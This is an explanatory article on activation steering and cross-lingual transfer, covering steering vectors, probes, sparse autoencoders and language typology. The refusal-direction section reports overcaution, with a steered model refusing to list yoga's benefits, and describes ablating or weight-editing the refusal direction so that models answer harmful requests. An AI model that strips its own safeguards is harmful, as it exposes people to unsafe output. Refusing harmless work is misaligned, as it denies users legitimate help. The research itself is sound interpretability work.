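# How a language's grammar limits activation steering and safety interventions

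## How steering vectors and refusal directions work

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. Researchers find a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that corresponds to a concept or behaviour, such as past tense, politeness or refusing a request. They then shift the activations along that direction while the model generates text. Researchers found most of the known directions using English text, and the same shift may not have the same effect in the dozens of other languages that models write in.

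Suppose a researcher uses English pairs such as "she walks home" and "she walked home" to compute a vector that pushes a model towards the past tense, then adds that vector while the model is writing Mandarin. Mandarin verbs have no past-tense ending, so the vector may make the model add a word like "yesterday", or it may have no visible effect. Turkish verbs do have past-tense endings, but a Turkish speaker must choose between one for witnessed events and one for events inferred or heard about, and the English pairs contain no information about that choice. If the vector has little effect in either language, grammar is one possible reason. Others are that the model was trained on too little text in that language, that the vector was weak even in English, or that the test could not detect the change. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how researchers build such vectors and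 what they compare them with.

### Activations and the residual stream

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and its state at a given layer is called the activation. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. Both add their results to the list, and the running total is called the residual stream. Later layers can use what an earlier layer added unless a layer in between cancels it, so a change at one layer can affect all the layers after it. After the final layer, the model turns the total at the last position into a probability for each possible next token.

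Just as a list of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, a list of four thousand numbers is a point in a space with four thousand dimensions, where the same arithmetic applies. A direction in that space is a way of moving the point. Steering is based on the assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, that concepts correspond to such directions or to small groups of them. Wu, Arora and colleagues note in *AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, that much of the field depends on this hypothesis.

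### Difference in means, addition and ablation

The simplest recipe for a steering vector is the difference in means. A researcher collects texts that show the concept and texts that do not, records the activation at the same layer and token position for each, averages the two groups separately and subtracts:

r = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation with the concept and μ₋ the average without it. Averaging removes whatever varies within both groups, such as topic, but any other consistent difference between the groups stays in the vector r. If the polite examples are all longer than the rude ones, r partly represents length.

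If each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, the average might be (5, 6) for harmful requests and (2, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is r = (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction as r and length 1.

Addition pushes an activation x along the vector, with a number α setting the strength:

x′ = x + αr

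With α = 1, steering moves a harmless request's activation from (1, 3) to (4, 7). Multiplying a point's entries by the matching entries of r̂ and adding the results gives its position along r̂. The request started at 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3 and ends at 8, just past the harmful average of 7.8. Later layers now receive something that resembles a harmful request, at least along this direction. Larger values of α move the activation further, but Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made models follow their instructions less well under every method they compared.

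Ablation removes the direction. It measures how far x extends along r̂ and subtracts exactly that much:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

The steered point (4, 7) has an extent of 8 along r̂, so ablation subtracts (4.8, 6.4) and leaves (−0.8, 0.6), whose extent is 0. The original point (1, 3) has an extent of 3, so ablation subtracts (1.8, 2.4) and also leaves (−0.8, 0.6). The results are identical because the two points differed only along r.

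### Reading a concept is not controlling it

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property, such as whether a subject is plural, from a model's activations. A linear probe also yields the direction that best separates the two classes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its known limitations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may even have learned something that happens to accompany the intended property instead of the property itself. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), one probe for harmful requests scored 98.8% on data like its training set but 7.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests.

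Wu and colleagues tested detection and steering for 500 concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. They scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and probes (0.940) and difference in means (0.942) did almost equally well. For steering, a judge model rated the output from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Probe directions scored 0.098 and difference in means 0.239, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. One likely reason the probes steered so poorly is that a classifier can rely on any small, dependable difference between the classes, including differences that the rest of the model doesn't use.

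Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between how well steering worked and the size of the gap between the two groups' activations.

A direction can also steer a model even when its probe classifies poorly, so comparing languages by probe accuracy alone can miss directions that work. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained probes on subject-verb agreement in seventeen languages, using the multilingual model XGLM-1.7B and minimal pairs (sentences identical except for the agreement error). The Turkish probe was right 49.3% of the time on Turkish, which is about chance. Rahbar then added each language's probe direction to the model's activations while it processed sentences in the other sixteen languages. On average, each of the seventeen directions, including the Turkish one, strengthened the model's preference for the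 grammatical sentence more than random directions did.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of equal length on questions with labelled answers. The standardised effect was 4.94 with the original labels and zero when the labels were reversed, so the steering vectors were at least partly pushing the model towards a label. A vector that mainly promotes certain English output forms could fail in Mandarin for that reason alone, regardless of Mandarin grammar.

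### Sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search

Sparse autoencoders are good for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, because they don't need someone to choose a concept and label examples of it first, as difference in means and probes do. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and learns to rebuild the original activation from the few that aren't. Each feature has its own direction in the residual stream, so a researcher can look at which texts activate it, name it, and add its direction to steer the model. The name is still a guess, and a feature that detects a concept well may steer poorly. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, features scored 0.695 for detection and 0.165 for steering. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual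 Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) cites two further problems: sparse autoencoders find "interpretable" features even in untrained models, and different training runs produce different features.

Boguraev and colleagues therefore chose distributed alignment search, which builds control into the search itself. It looks for a small subspace, often a single direction, that carries one variable and leaves everything else alone. The researcher takes two sentences that differ only in that variable, such as "the man near the cabinet" and "the men near the cabinet". The first is the base b and the second the source s. For a single direction a of length one, the intervention is

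b′ = b + (s · a − b · a) a

The base takes the source's position along a and keeps all its other properties. If a is (0.6, 0.8), the base (1, 3) lies at 3 along a. If the source lies at 8, the base moves 5 units and lands on (4, 7), as in the addition example. Here, however, the source sentence determines the distance, and a training procedure finds a by adjusting it until the swap makes the model continue with "are" instead of "is".

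A direction that passes this test on new sentences controls the model's output, which neither a probe nor a feature label can establish. It is less certain what the direction represents. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, reported a perfect match for a variable encoding whether one expression entails another, but then found that this representation could be broken down into parts that encoded the identity of the words. A search with this much freedom might also find a direction that can be made to produce almost any output. To check for this, Boguraev and colleagues paired "the man" and "the men" with the unrelated continuations "dog" and "run". A direction specific to grammatical number should have no effect on this control. The directions they had learned transferred significantly better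 to other languages than to the control.

### The refusal direction

The best-known use of these tools in AI safety is to study and control refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied thirteen open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets, at every layer and at each template token between the user's request and the model's reply. They then chose the candidate direction that worked best on a separate validation set. Ablating it had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and the model's behavior had to stay otherwise much the same.

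Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Ablating the direction at every layer and position sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues also made the ablation permanent by editing the weights so that no part of the model could write along the direction. On HarmBench, this raised the share of requests that Qwen 7B answered harmfully from 7.0% to 79.2%. The edit barely changed general ability. Llama 3 70B scored 79.9% on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, before the edit and 79.8% after.

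The refusal direction is named for what it does, and Arditi and colleagues allow that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarises two later findings. One group found families of directions that can each mediate refusal, and another separated a direction for judging a request harmful from a direction for refusing it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Many of these directions were far from parallel, but adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. Ablation was more selective, since a model with the safety direction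 removed still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

The 2024 procedure used English prompts, and one of its two scores counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock English phrase like "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Most other safety research also used only English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) counted 118 English-only safety papers in 2024 and 35 others, with English appearing nearly ten times as often as Chinese. About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively English. Researchers who wanted to compute a refusal direction had English material available but would have had to create material in other languages. Wang, Wang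 and colleagues (2025) did so in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated the prompts into thirteen languages, collected the words that typically open refusals in each, and reported that the English direction also works in the other languages.

### What a transferred vector has to beat

Cross-lingual transfer occurs when a probe or intervention derived from one language (the source) also works in another (the target). A change in output after steering is not enough to show transfer, because almost any disturbance of the activations changes the output. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13% just by adding random directions. The first baseline is therefore a random direction of equal size, applied at the same place.

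Steering experiments should compare the real vector with several random directions, because the effect of a single one may not be typical. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the rate of the outcome under test by 6.58 percentage points, and another might have had a different effect. Rahbar averaged over twenty. Random directions should also get the same tuning as the real vector, since a search over layers, strengths and positions can find settings at which even a random vector helps. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) attributes the small gap between real and random vectors on one task partly to this effect. On a second task the gap was wider, at 65.87 for each language's own vector against 62.43 for random vectors of equal size.

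The second baseline is steering with the target language's own direction, which shows how much steering can achieve in that language without transfer. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report both baselines in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*. They gave models a plain image caption to continue, steered them towards metaphor, idiom, irony or sarcasm, and had another model judge whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech. The table gives the percentage of continuations that contained it, for some of their targets.

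| Target language and model | No steering | Random vector | Own direction | Other languages' directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Qwen3-8B | 14.7 | 15.0 | 28.0 | 24.1 |
| German, Qwen3-8B | 7.8 | 7.6 | 20.2 | 27.2 |
| Bengali, Qwen3-8B | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Bengali, Ministral-3-8B | 8.3 | 9.6 | 20.6 | 13.3 |

In Qwen3-8B, Bengali's own direction barely works and directions from other languages have no effect, so this is not clear evidence of a failure to transfer. In Ministral-3-8B, Bengali's own direction is effective, and the others deliver about 40% of its gain. Bengali grammar cannot explain this difference because it is the same in both cases. The German row suggests that a language's own direction may not set the upper limit on the gain, since it is estimated from a limited set of examples. For German metaphor and irony, Liu and colleagues had only 200 figurative sentences,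 compared with up to 500 elsewhere.

Rahbar's agreement experiment also had both baselines. Relative to random directions, a language's own direction shifted the model's preference for the grammatical sentence by 6.21 nats (units of log-probability) on average, and another language's direction shifted it by 2.85. These shifts multiply the odds in favour of the grammatical sentence by about 500 and about 17, respectively, so steering with another language's direction does have an effect in this experiment, but a much weaker one than steering with the language's own.

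The second baseline cannot exist for some concepts. Boguraev and colleagues could not include Chinese in their number-agreement experiment because it has no grammatical number, so there are no minimal pairs from which to learn a direction.

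## How languages differ in what their grammar expresses

Chinese has no pair of forms like "dog" and "dogs", but Chinese speakers can still talk about several dogs. They can use a number or a word meaning "many", or leave the information out when the listener already has it. English speakers must choose between "dog" and "dogs" every time, even in "three dogs", where "three" already means more than one.

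### Four kinds of encoding

A language encodes a concept grammatically when its grammar requires speakers to mark it, as English does with past time and the plural. It encodes a concept lexically when speakers express it with optional words, such as "yesterday" or "reportedly", and contextually when listeners infer it from the situation or the surrounding text. A language may also have no usual way to convey a concept through grammar, words or context. It can also encode the same concept in several ways. For example, "She walked home yesterday" conveys past time both grammatically and lexically.

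A good test of whether a grammar encodes a concept is whether speakers have to mark it even when the marking adds no information. *The Past Tense*, a chapter by Dahl and Velupillai in the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), gives the example "The temperature was below zero yesterday at noon". "Yesterday at noon" gives the time more precisely than "was" does, but English still doesn't allow "is" there. Indonesian has no such rule, so *air itu dingin* can mean either "the water is cold" or "the water was cold". Of the 222 languages in the chapter's sample, 134 mark past time in the grammar, and 40 of those also mark how long ago something happened. Yagua, a language of Peru, has five past suffixes, for ranges from a few hours ago to the distant or legendary past.

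A compulsory grammatical marker can be a separate word instead of an ending. In English, for example, "I fed dog" is ungrammatical without "the" or another determiner before "dog". Vietnamese has none of Latin's endings. Taguchi and Sproat (2025) point out in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* that it expresses some of the same information through uninflected words and fixed word order.

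### What speakers must say and what they can say

In his 1959 essay *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation*, the linguist Roman Jakobson argued that languages differ in "what they must convey and not in what they may convey". One of his examples is "I hired a worker". To translate this accurately into Russian, a translator must know whether the hiring was completed and whether the worker was a man or a woman, because the choice of Russian verb and noun depends on these facts. English, in turn, requires a choice between "hired" and "have hired" and between "a worker" and "the worker", and the Russian sentence doesn't determine either choice. Translating the isolated sentence back and forth several times could lose its original content entirely, though more context would reduce the loss.

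Translation is harder when the target language has a grammatical category that the source language lacks, because the translator must supply information that the original doesn't contain. "She has brothers" doesn't specify whether she has exactly two or more than two, so a translator into a language with a dual, a form for exactly two, has to pick one form or write out both possibilities. In the other direction, the translator can use words in place of the missing category. For example, the Old Russian dual form of "brother" becomes "two brothers" in English.

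Steering may show the same asymmetry. A vector built from Turkish examples of witnessed and reported events could add "apparently" or "reportedly" to English output, but a vector for the English past tense doesn't specify which Turkish past-tense ending to use.

Jakobson held that every language can convey all "cognitive experience", and that speakers fill gaps with loanwords, coinages and descriptions. Writers of Chukchi, in northeastern Siberia, called a screw a "rotating nail" and chalk "writing soap". English has no equivalent of Yagua's suffix for events between a week and a month ago, but its speakers can name the interval. Comrie (2012), in *Degrees of remoteness*, gives "five minutes ago" as an example of how easily words make such distinctions.

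But Jakobson's claim is partly true by definition. He held that the cognitive side of language requires speakers to be able to restate things in other words, which makes untranslatable cognitive content "a contradiction in terms". He also made an exception for jokes, dreams, magic and above all poetry, where grammatical categories carry meaning. In a 1915 test in Moscow, Russians who imagined the days of the week as people made Monday, Tuesday and Thursday men and Wednesday, Friday and Saturday women, without realising that they were following the nouns' grammatical gender. An English speaker can describe that association, but an ordinary English sentence about Friday doesn't convey it.

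Steering changes the probability of each next token, so steering a language model toward an eight-word description that people rarely write is probably much harder than steering it toward a common word ending. Steering can therefore fail to make a model express a concept in a language even though a translator could express it.

### Five concepts in five languages

The table classifies five concepts by how speakers usually express them. The Mandarin and Japanese entries are based on WALS values, as copied in CALS's *Features for Mandarin* and *Features for Japanese*. The Turkish entries on past time, source of knowledge and politeness are also based on WALS. The example words, the other Turkish entries and several of the English and Spanish ones come from textbook grammar. Capital letters in the Turkish endings stand for sounds that change to match the rest of the word.

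| Concept | English | Mandarin | Turkish | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past time | Grammatical: "walked" | Lexical or contextual: *zuótiān*, "yesterday" | Grammatical: *-DI*, *-mIş* | Grammatical: *-ta* | Grammatical: *caminó* |
| Plural number | Grammatical: "dogs" | Lexical or contextual; optional *-men* on nouns for people | Grammatical: *-lAr*, usually absent after numerals | Lexical or contextual; optional *-tachi* on nouns for people | Grammatical: *perros* |
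| Source of knowledge | Lexical: "reportedly" | Lexical: *tīngshuō*, "I hear" | Grammatical: *-DI* or *-mIş* | Grammatical forms for indirect knowledge only: *sō da* | Lexical: *al parecer* |
| Politeness to the addressee | Lexical: "please", "sir" | Grammatical in the pronoun: *nǐ* or *nín* | Grammatical in pronoun and verb: *sen* or *siz* | Grammatical in the verb: *aru* or *arimasu* | Grammatical in pronoun and verb: *tú* or *usted* |
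| A person's gender | Grammatical in the pronoun: "he" or "she" | Grammatical in the written pronoun: 他 or 她 | Lexical or contextual; *o* means both "he" and "she" | Pronouns *kare* and *kanojo*, often left out | Grammatical in pronouns and adjectives: *cansado* or *cansada* |

Several of these entries are simplified. Mandarin, for example, marks its verbs for aspect rather than tense. Tense places an event before, during or after the moment of speaking, while aspect presents it as complete or ongoing. The particle *le* after a verb presents the event as complete. It can be omitted from sentences about the past and can appear in sentences about the future, as in *wǒ míngtiān chī le fàn jiù qù*, "I'll go tomorrow once I've eaten".

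Dahl and Velupillai note that forms for completed events refer to the past by default. An English past-tense vector might therefore make a model write *le*, the Chinese particle for completed events, more often, and the researcher would have to decide whether that counts as success. Linguists also disagree about whether Chinese is tenseless, and some analyse particles in several dialects as tense markers.

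Linguists disagree about what the verb endings in Turkish *geldi* and *gelmiş* mean. Both words translate as "came". De Haan's WALS entry, *Datapoint Turkish / Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, glosses the first as witnessed by the speaker and the second as unwitnessed. Other linguists regard *-DI*, the ending in *geldi*, as a plain past tense and think that listeners infer from context that the speaker witnessed the event. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) had 75 native speakers complete sentences that attributed news to someone else. Trust in the source affected the choice of ending even though the news was always second-hand. Among the answers with one of the two endings, 67.7% had *-DI* when the source was trustworthy, such as a text message from the city, and 51.8% when it was someone like a neighbour.

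Gemma 3 27B, Google's open model, shifted in the same direction on a larger set of such sentences, but it used *-DI* in 98.5% and 88.9% of its usable answers. If an English past-tense vector made this model write mostly *-DI* in Turkish, its existing tendency to use *-DI* would be enough to explain the ending.

Some languages make it harder than others to avoid marking politeness. A Mandarin speaker can often leave out the pronoun and so avoid choosing between the informal *nǐ* and the polite *nín*. In Turkish and Spanish, the verb ending also changes, so leaving out the pronoun doesn't avoid the choice. Japanese speakers avoid pronouns for "you" out of politeness (Helmbrecht, *Datapoint Japanese / Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns*), but they still have to choose a verb form. The teaching notes in UNC's *Dimensions of politeness in Japanese* (2021) contrast the informal *kaigi-ga aru*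 with the formal *kaigi-ga arimasu*, both meaning "there is a meeting". The speaker has to decide how formally to treat the listener even though the sentence doesn't mention them. Pairs of polite and rude English requests lack this contrast and differ instead in words like "please" and in how direct the request is.

Written language matters more than speech for gender because language models learn from text. Mandarin 他 ("he") and 她 ("she") sound the same, but a model receives two characters, so an English gender vector has a written distinction to act on. In *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns*, Siewierska found no gender distinctions in the pronouns of 254 of 378 languages. Spanish pronouns make more gender distinctions than English ones, including separate words for an all-female "we" (*nosotras*) and a "we" that includes men (*nosotros*).

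Arabic divides grammatical number differently from English. *Kitāb* is one book, *kitābān* is exactly two and *kutub* is three or more. English uses "books" for two or more, so a plural vector built from English doesn't distinguish the Arabic dual from the plural. Steering an Arabic sentence with it could produce either form, and a test that accepts only the plural would count a dual as a failure.

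### WALS, Grambank and URIEL

Researchers who compare more than a few languages rely on databases. One of these, WALS, has 192 features and 2,660 languages, according to *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026). Each feature is a question, such as how a language marks the plural, and experts use published descriptions to choose each language's answer from a fixed set of values. The features also cover sounds and vocabulary, and 56 of them are about word order. WALS contains only 76,475 of about 510,000 possible values, or 15%, and the number of languages with a value for a given word-order feature ranges from 5 to 1,518.

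Grambank concentrates on grammar, and its features are written as questions, many with yes-or-no answers. According to *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (Zhang, Aycock and Miyao, 2026), it has 195 features for 2,467 languages. Its data are more complete, at least for languages with some digital text. For the 195 languages in the paper's benchmark, Grambank has answers to 32,040 of the 38,025 questions, or 84%. The gaps can still affect major languages. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (Harmsen, Garst and colleagues, 2026) kept only languages with at least 70% coverage in Grambank, and its final set of 24 included neither Spanish nor German.

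The two databases can also differ on what looks like the same question. The WALS chapter on past tense counts any grammatical marking, including constructions with a separate auxiliary verb. Grambank's *Feature GB083* counts only markers that attach to the verb as an affix or clitic, or that change the verb's own form or tone. A language with a compulsory but free-standing past particle could therefore count as marking the past in WALS but not on this Grambank feature.

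Two features in the same database can also group the same languages differently. In WALS, *Datapoint Mandarin / Coding of Nominal Plurality* (Dryer) gives Mandarin the value "plural suffix". English has the same value, while Japanese has "no plural". *Datapoint Mandarin / Occurrence of Nominal Plurality* (Haspelmath) describes the Mandarin plural as optional and restricted to nouns for humans, and here Japanese has the same value as Mandarin. Haspelmath's feature is probably more useful for predicting whether a plural vector will work, because it records whether speakers have to use the plural.

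URIEL, which Patrick Littell and colleagues described in 2017, combines WALS with several other sources. The lang2vec software returns a language's URIEL entries as a list of numbers. URIEL splits features with many values into yes-or-no questions. Basic word order, for example, becomes one question about subject-verb-object order, another about subject-object-verb order, and so on. URIEL can also fill in missing values with predictions from languages that are related, nearby or otherwise similar. These predictions let researchers compare almost any two languages, but they tend to make a poorly documented language look more like its relatives and neighbours than it may really be.

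Language models could also fill the gaps, but they seem to work best for languages that experts have already described well. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna only the name of each language, and it correctly answered 82.6% of questions about 22 core Grambank features, compared with 60.5% for always choosing the most common answer worldwide. They then tested two open models on 24 languages that none of their models could identify from text, and neither did better than always choosing the most common answer.

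### How typological distance is computed

With two languages' answers in hand, the simplest typological distance is the share of features on which they differ, counting only features with a value for both:

d = (number of features that differ) / (number of features known for both)

Many studies use cosine distance instead. It treats each language's answers as a vector, u or v, and measures the angle between them:

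d = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Both measures give 0 for identical languages. The table below shows ten yes-or-no features of three invented languages, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Feature | Language A | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb before object | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prepositions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Relative clause after noun | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adjective before noun | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compulsory past tense | 1 | 0 | 1 |
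| Case endings on nouns | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Question particle at the end | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Verb agrees with object | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tone distinguishes words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Numeral classifiers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B differ on one feature out of ten, so their distance is 0.1. A and C differ on six, so theirs is 0.6. Cosine distance gives nearly the same results. A has five yeses and B has four, all shared with A, so their distance is 1 − 4/√20, or about 0.11. A and C have five yeses each and share two, so theirs is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. On either measure, B looks like the safer target for a vector from A. For a past-tense vector, however, the only feature that directly concerns the concept favors C, because C matches A on that feature and B does not.

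Mandarin, like English, puts the verb before the object and uses prepositions, while Japanese puts the verb last and uses postpositions. But English and Japanese both have a past tense, and Mandarin does not. In an overall comparison of languages, the many word-order features can easily outweigh the one or two features that matter for a particular concept.

The distance between two languages is also the same in both directions, so it cannot represent the asymmetry that Jakobson found in translation. Translating from a language that marks the source of knowledge into one that doesn't may be easier than the reverse.

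Harmsen and colleagues studied training rather than steering. For 552 ordered pairs of languages, they tried to predict how much training a model on one language helps it with another, and individual language features predicted this far better than a single similarity score. When they held out one language at a time, predictions from an overall similarity score had a correlation of 0.037 with the measured benefit, which is close to useless. Predictions from a model given the WALS and Grambank features separately had a correlation of 0.705.

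This doesn't show that the relevant grammatical feature is what matters. A model given information such as script, language family and amount of Wikipedia text reached 0.62, and with so few languages, the grammatical features' advantage could be chance. The features that seemed most important also changed almost completely depending on which language the researchers held out, which suggests that many of them carry the same rough information about which languages are alike. Testing whether distance predicts the success of steering requires separate experiments.

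### The argument from grammar

These differences are the basis for expecting English steering vectors to fail in other languages. The argument has four premises:

1. A steering vector captures whatever consistently differs between its two sets of examples.
2. English examples express the contrast in particular forms, such as the ending in "walked".
3. Other languages express the same concept in other forms, in optional words or not at all.
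4. The model cannot turn a push towards the English forms into a push towards the other language's means of expression.

If all four premises are true, an English vector should be weaker in other languages, and weakest in those where speakers don't have to mark the concept. The conclusion doesn't follow without the fourth premise, which people sometimes leave out.

The first premise describes how the difference in means works. The second is true but less damaging than it looks. "Walked", "went" and "was" don't share an ending, so averaging over many verbs removes most of what is specific to any one of them. What remains includes past time itself and a general tendency to choose English past forms. English examples usually can't separate these because they nearly always occur together, but the exceptions might help. "If I won the lottery tomorrow" uses a past form to talk about the future,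 and "so yesterday this man walks in" describes a past event in the present tense. A vector that represents time should group the second example with ordinary past-tense sentences, while a vector that represents verb forms should group the first with them.

The third premise holds better for some concepts than for others. It holds for past time in Mandarin and for source of knowledge in Turkish, but it hardly applies to refusal. None of the five languages in the table has a verb ending for turning down a request, and speakers of all five refuse in ordinary words, much as English speakers do. A refusal in Japanese needs a polite or plain verb form, but so does almost every other Japanese sentence. If a refusal direction from English works badly in another language, that language's grammar is therefore an unlikely explanation.

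The main objection is to the fourth premise. A multilingual model might convert text into something close to language-neutral meaning in its middle layers, and choose the words of a particular language only near the end. A past-tense vector added in the middle layers would then mean "this happened earlier", and the later layers would express it with *-ta* in Japanese and perhaps with *zuótiān* in Mandarin. Translation makes this plausible, because a model that correctly translates "she walked home" into Japanese must carry the information about time from an English verb to a Japanese ending. But the model could do this differently for each pair of languages, and it might not use the direction that a researcher computes from English sentences. Comparing the directions for number, gender and tense across languages would test the objection more directly.

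Even with shared meaning, no later layer can recover information that the English examples lacked, so the model would still have to choose a Turkish ending on other grounds. Training might also make the concept of how a speaker knows something weaker in some languages. A model has to track this to predict Turkish text well, because the next verb ending may depend on it. Predicting English text requires this less often.

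Compulsory marking also affects what an experimenter can see. If a vector does convey past time to a model writing Mandarin, the model may still write *wǒ qù tā jiā*, as it would have without steering. This sentence can mean either "I go to his home" or "I went to his home". A test that counts past-tense verbs would find none with or without steering. The experimenter would have to look for time words and *le*, or ask a judge when the events in the whole passage took place.

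Comparing English, Mandarin and Japanese could help separate grammar from the other explanations. If compulsory tense marking matters most, an English past-tense vector should work better in Japanese than in Mandarin, even though Japanese word order is less like that of English. If similar word order matters more, the vector should work better in Mandarin. Scarce training data is unlikely to explain either result, since models have seen plenty of text in both Mandarin and Japanese.

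## Whether number, gender and tense share a direction across languages

An English past-tense vector could work in Turkish if the model represents past time with the same direction in both languages and selects the verb ending in later layers. Researchers look for such shared directions by comparing which features matter for a concept in each language and by trying to steer several languages with the same feature.

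### Shared features in Llama-3 and Aya-23

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) compared 23 languages in Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for these 23 languages. For each language and concept, such as past tense in French, they trained a probe on middle-layer activations from sentences with grammatical labels.

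They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer of each model, which split the activations into about 33,000 features. They estimated each feature's influence on a probe by multiplying the probe's sensitivity to the feature by the difference in the feature's activation between a sentence with the concept and one without it. They then compared the 32 most influential features for each probe.

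The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the share of all features on either list that were on both. Two lists of 32 with that overlap share about 21 features, while two random lists would usually share none. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The overlap was similar in the two models, so a model doesn't seem to need balanced training data to develop shared features.

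Some of this overlap isn't specific to one concept, since different concepts also shared 13.9% of their features on average. Masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%. Languages often mark both on the same word, as French does with *il* ("he"), so a feature for one tends to be active when the other is present.

Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated features and measured the probes again. Removing every feature listed for at least two languages lowered the average performance of the Llama-3 probes to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop. Brinkmann and colleagues call this near chance, although chance would be 50% for a balanced yes-or-no question.

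The ablation is weaker evidence about the model itself. The researchers picked these features because the probes depended on them, so removing them was bound to hurt the probes. The project page for *Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* describes the drop as a decline in the model's own ability to predict grammatical properties, but the experiment measured only the probes.

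The autoencoders may also have made the languages seem to share more than they do, because their training text was mostly English. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that English-only autoencoders represent features specific to other languages weakly or lose them. If the autoencoder has no feature for a distinction found only in Turkish, the Turkish lists can contain only features that other languages might use too. The Llama-3 autoencoder did reconstruct activations better for English (0.93) than for Turkish (0.85) or Chinese (0.81). A score of 1 means that the reconstruction works as well as the original activations, and 0 means that it works no better than deleting them.

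Each comparison also covers only the languages whose data are labeled for the concept. The overlap for past tense therefore can't show how a model represents past time in a language without a past tense.

### Changing a translation with one feature

Steering gives better evidence that the model uses the shared features. Brinkmann and colleagues had the model translate short sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they held one shared feature at a high value. Holding a past-tense feature high, for example, should turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense translation. To score this, they passed the translation through the model without steering and checked whether the probe's label had changed.

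A single feature was often enough to change the tense, number or gender, though for some concepts it often failed. It rarely changed concepts other than the intended one. Turkish is unrelated to English and its verb endings look nothing like English ones, so a feature that produces a past tense in both languages probably doesn't just promote English word forms. This is evidence against the fourth premise of the argument from grammar, that a model cannot turn a push towards English forms into a push towards another language's forms.

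However, the evidence covers only languages whose grammar marks the concept. All four languages have a past tense, and the researchers left out Turkish gender because Turkish doesn't mark it. Their sample Turkish sentences use the past ending *-DI*, as in *hastaydı* ("was ill"), rather than *-mIş*, the past ending for unwitnessed events. The features also came from lists based on many languages. The experiment therefore tested whether languages share a feature, which is easier than finding a feature using English alone and making it work in other languages.

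Brinkmann and colleagues tuned the steering by hand. They chose each feature by looking at the text that activated it, then tried several strengths and kept the one that worked best. For ordinary sentences from a translation benchmark, they had to tune the strength separately for each concept and language. Some interventions still failed, and others made the model write nonsense, which can also change the label a probe assigns. They did not use random features as a baseline, so the success rates may overstate the effect.

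### Tense in eight languages

In *TenseLoC*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) looked for tense in Llama-3.1-8B using English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Thai. Only Thai has no tense inflection. Its verbs never change form, and speakers use time words or particles such as *láew* ("already") and *jà* ("will") to indicate time.

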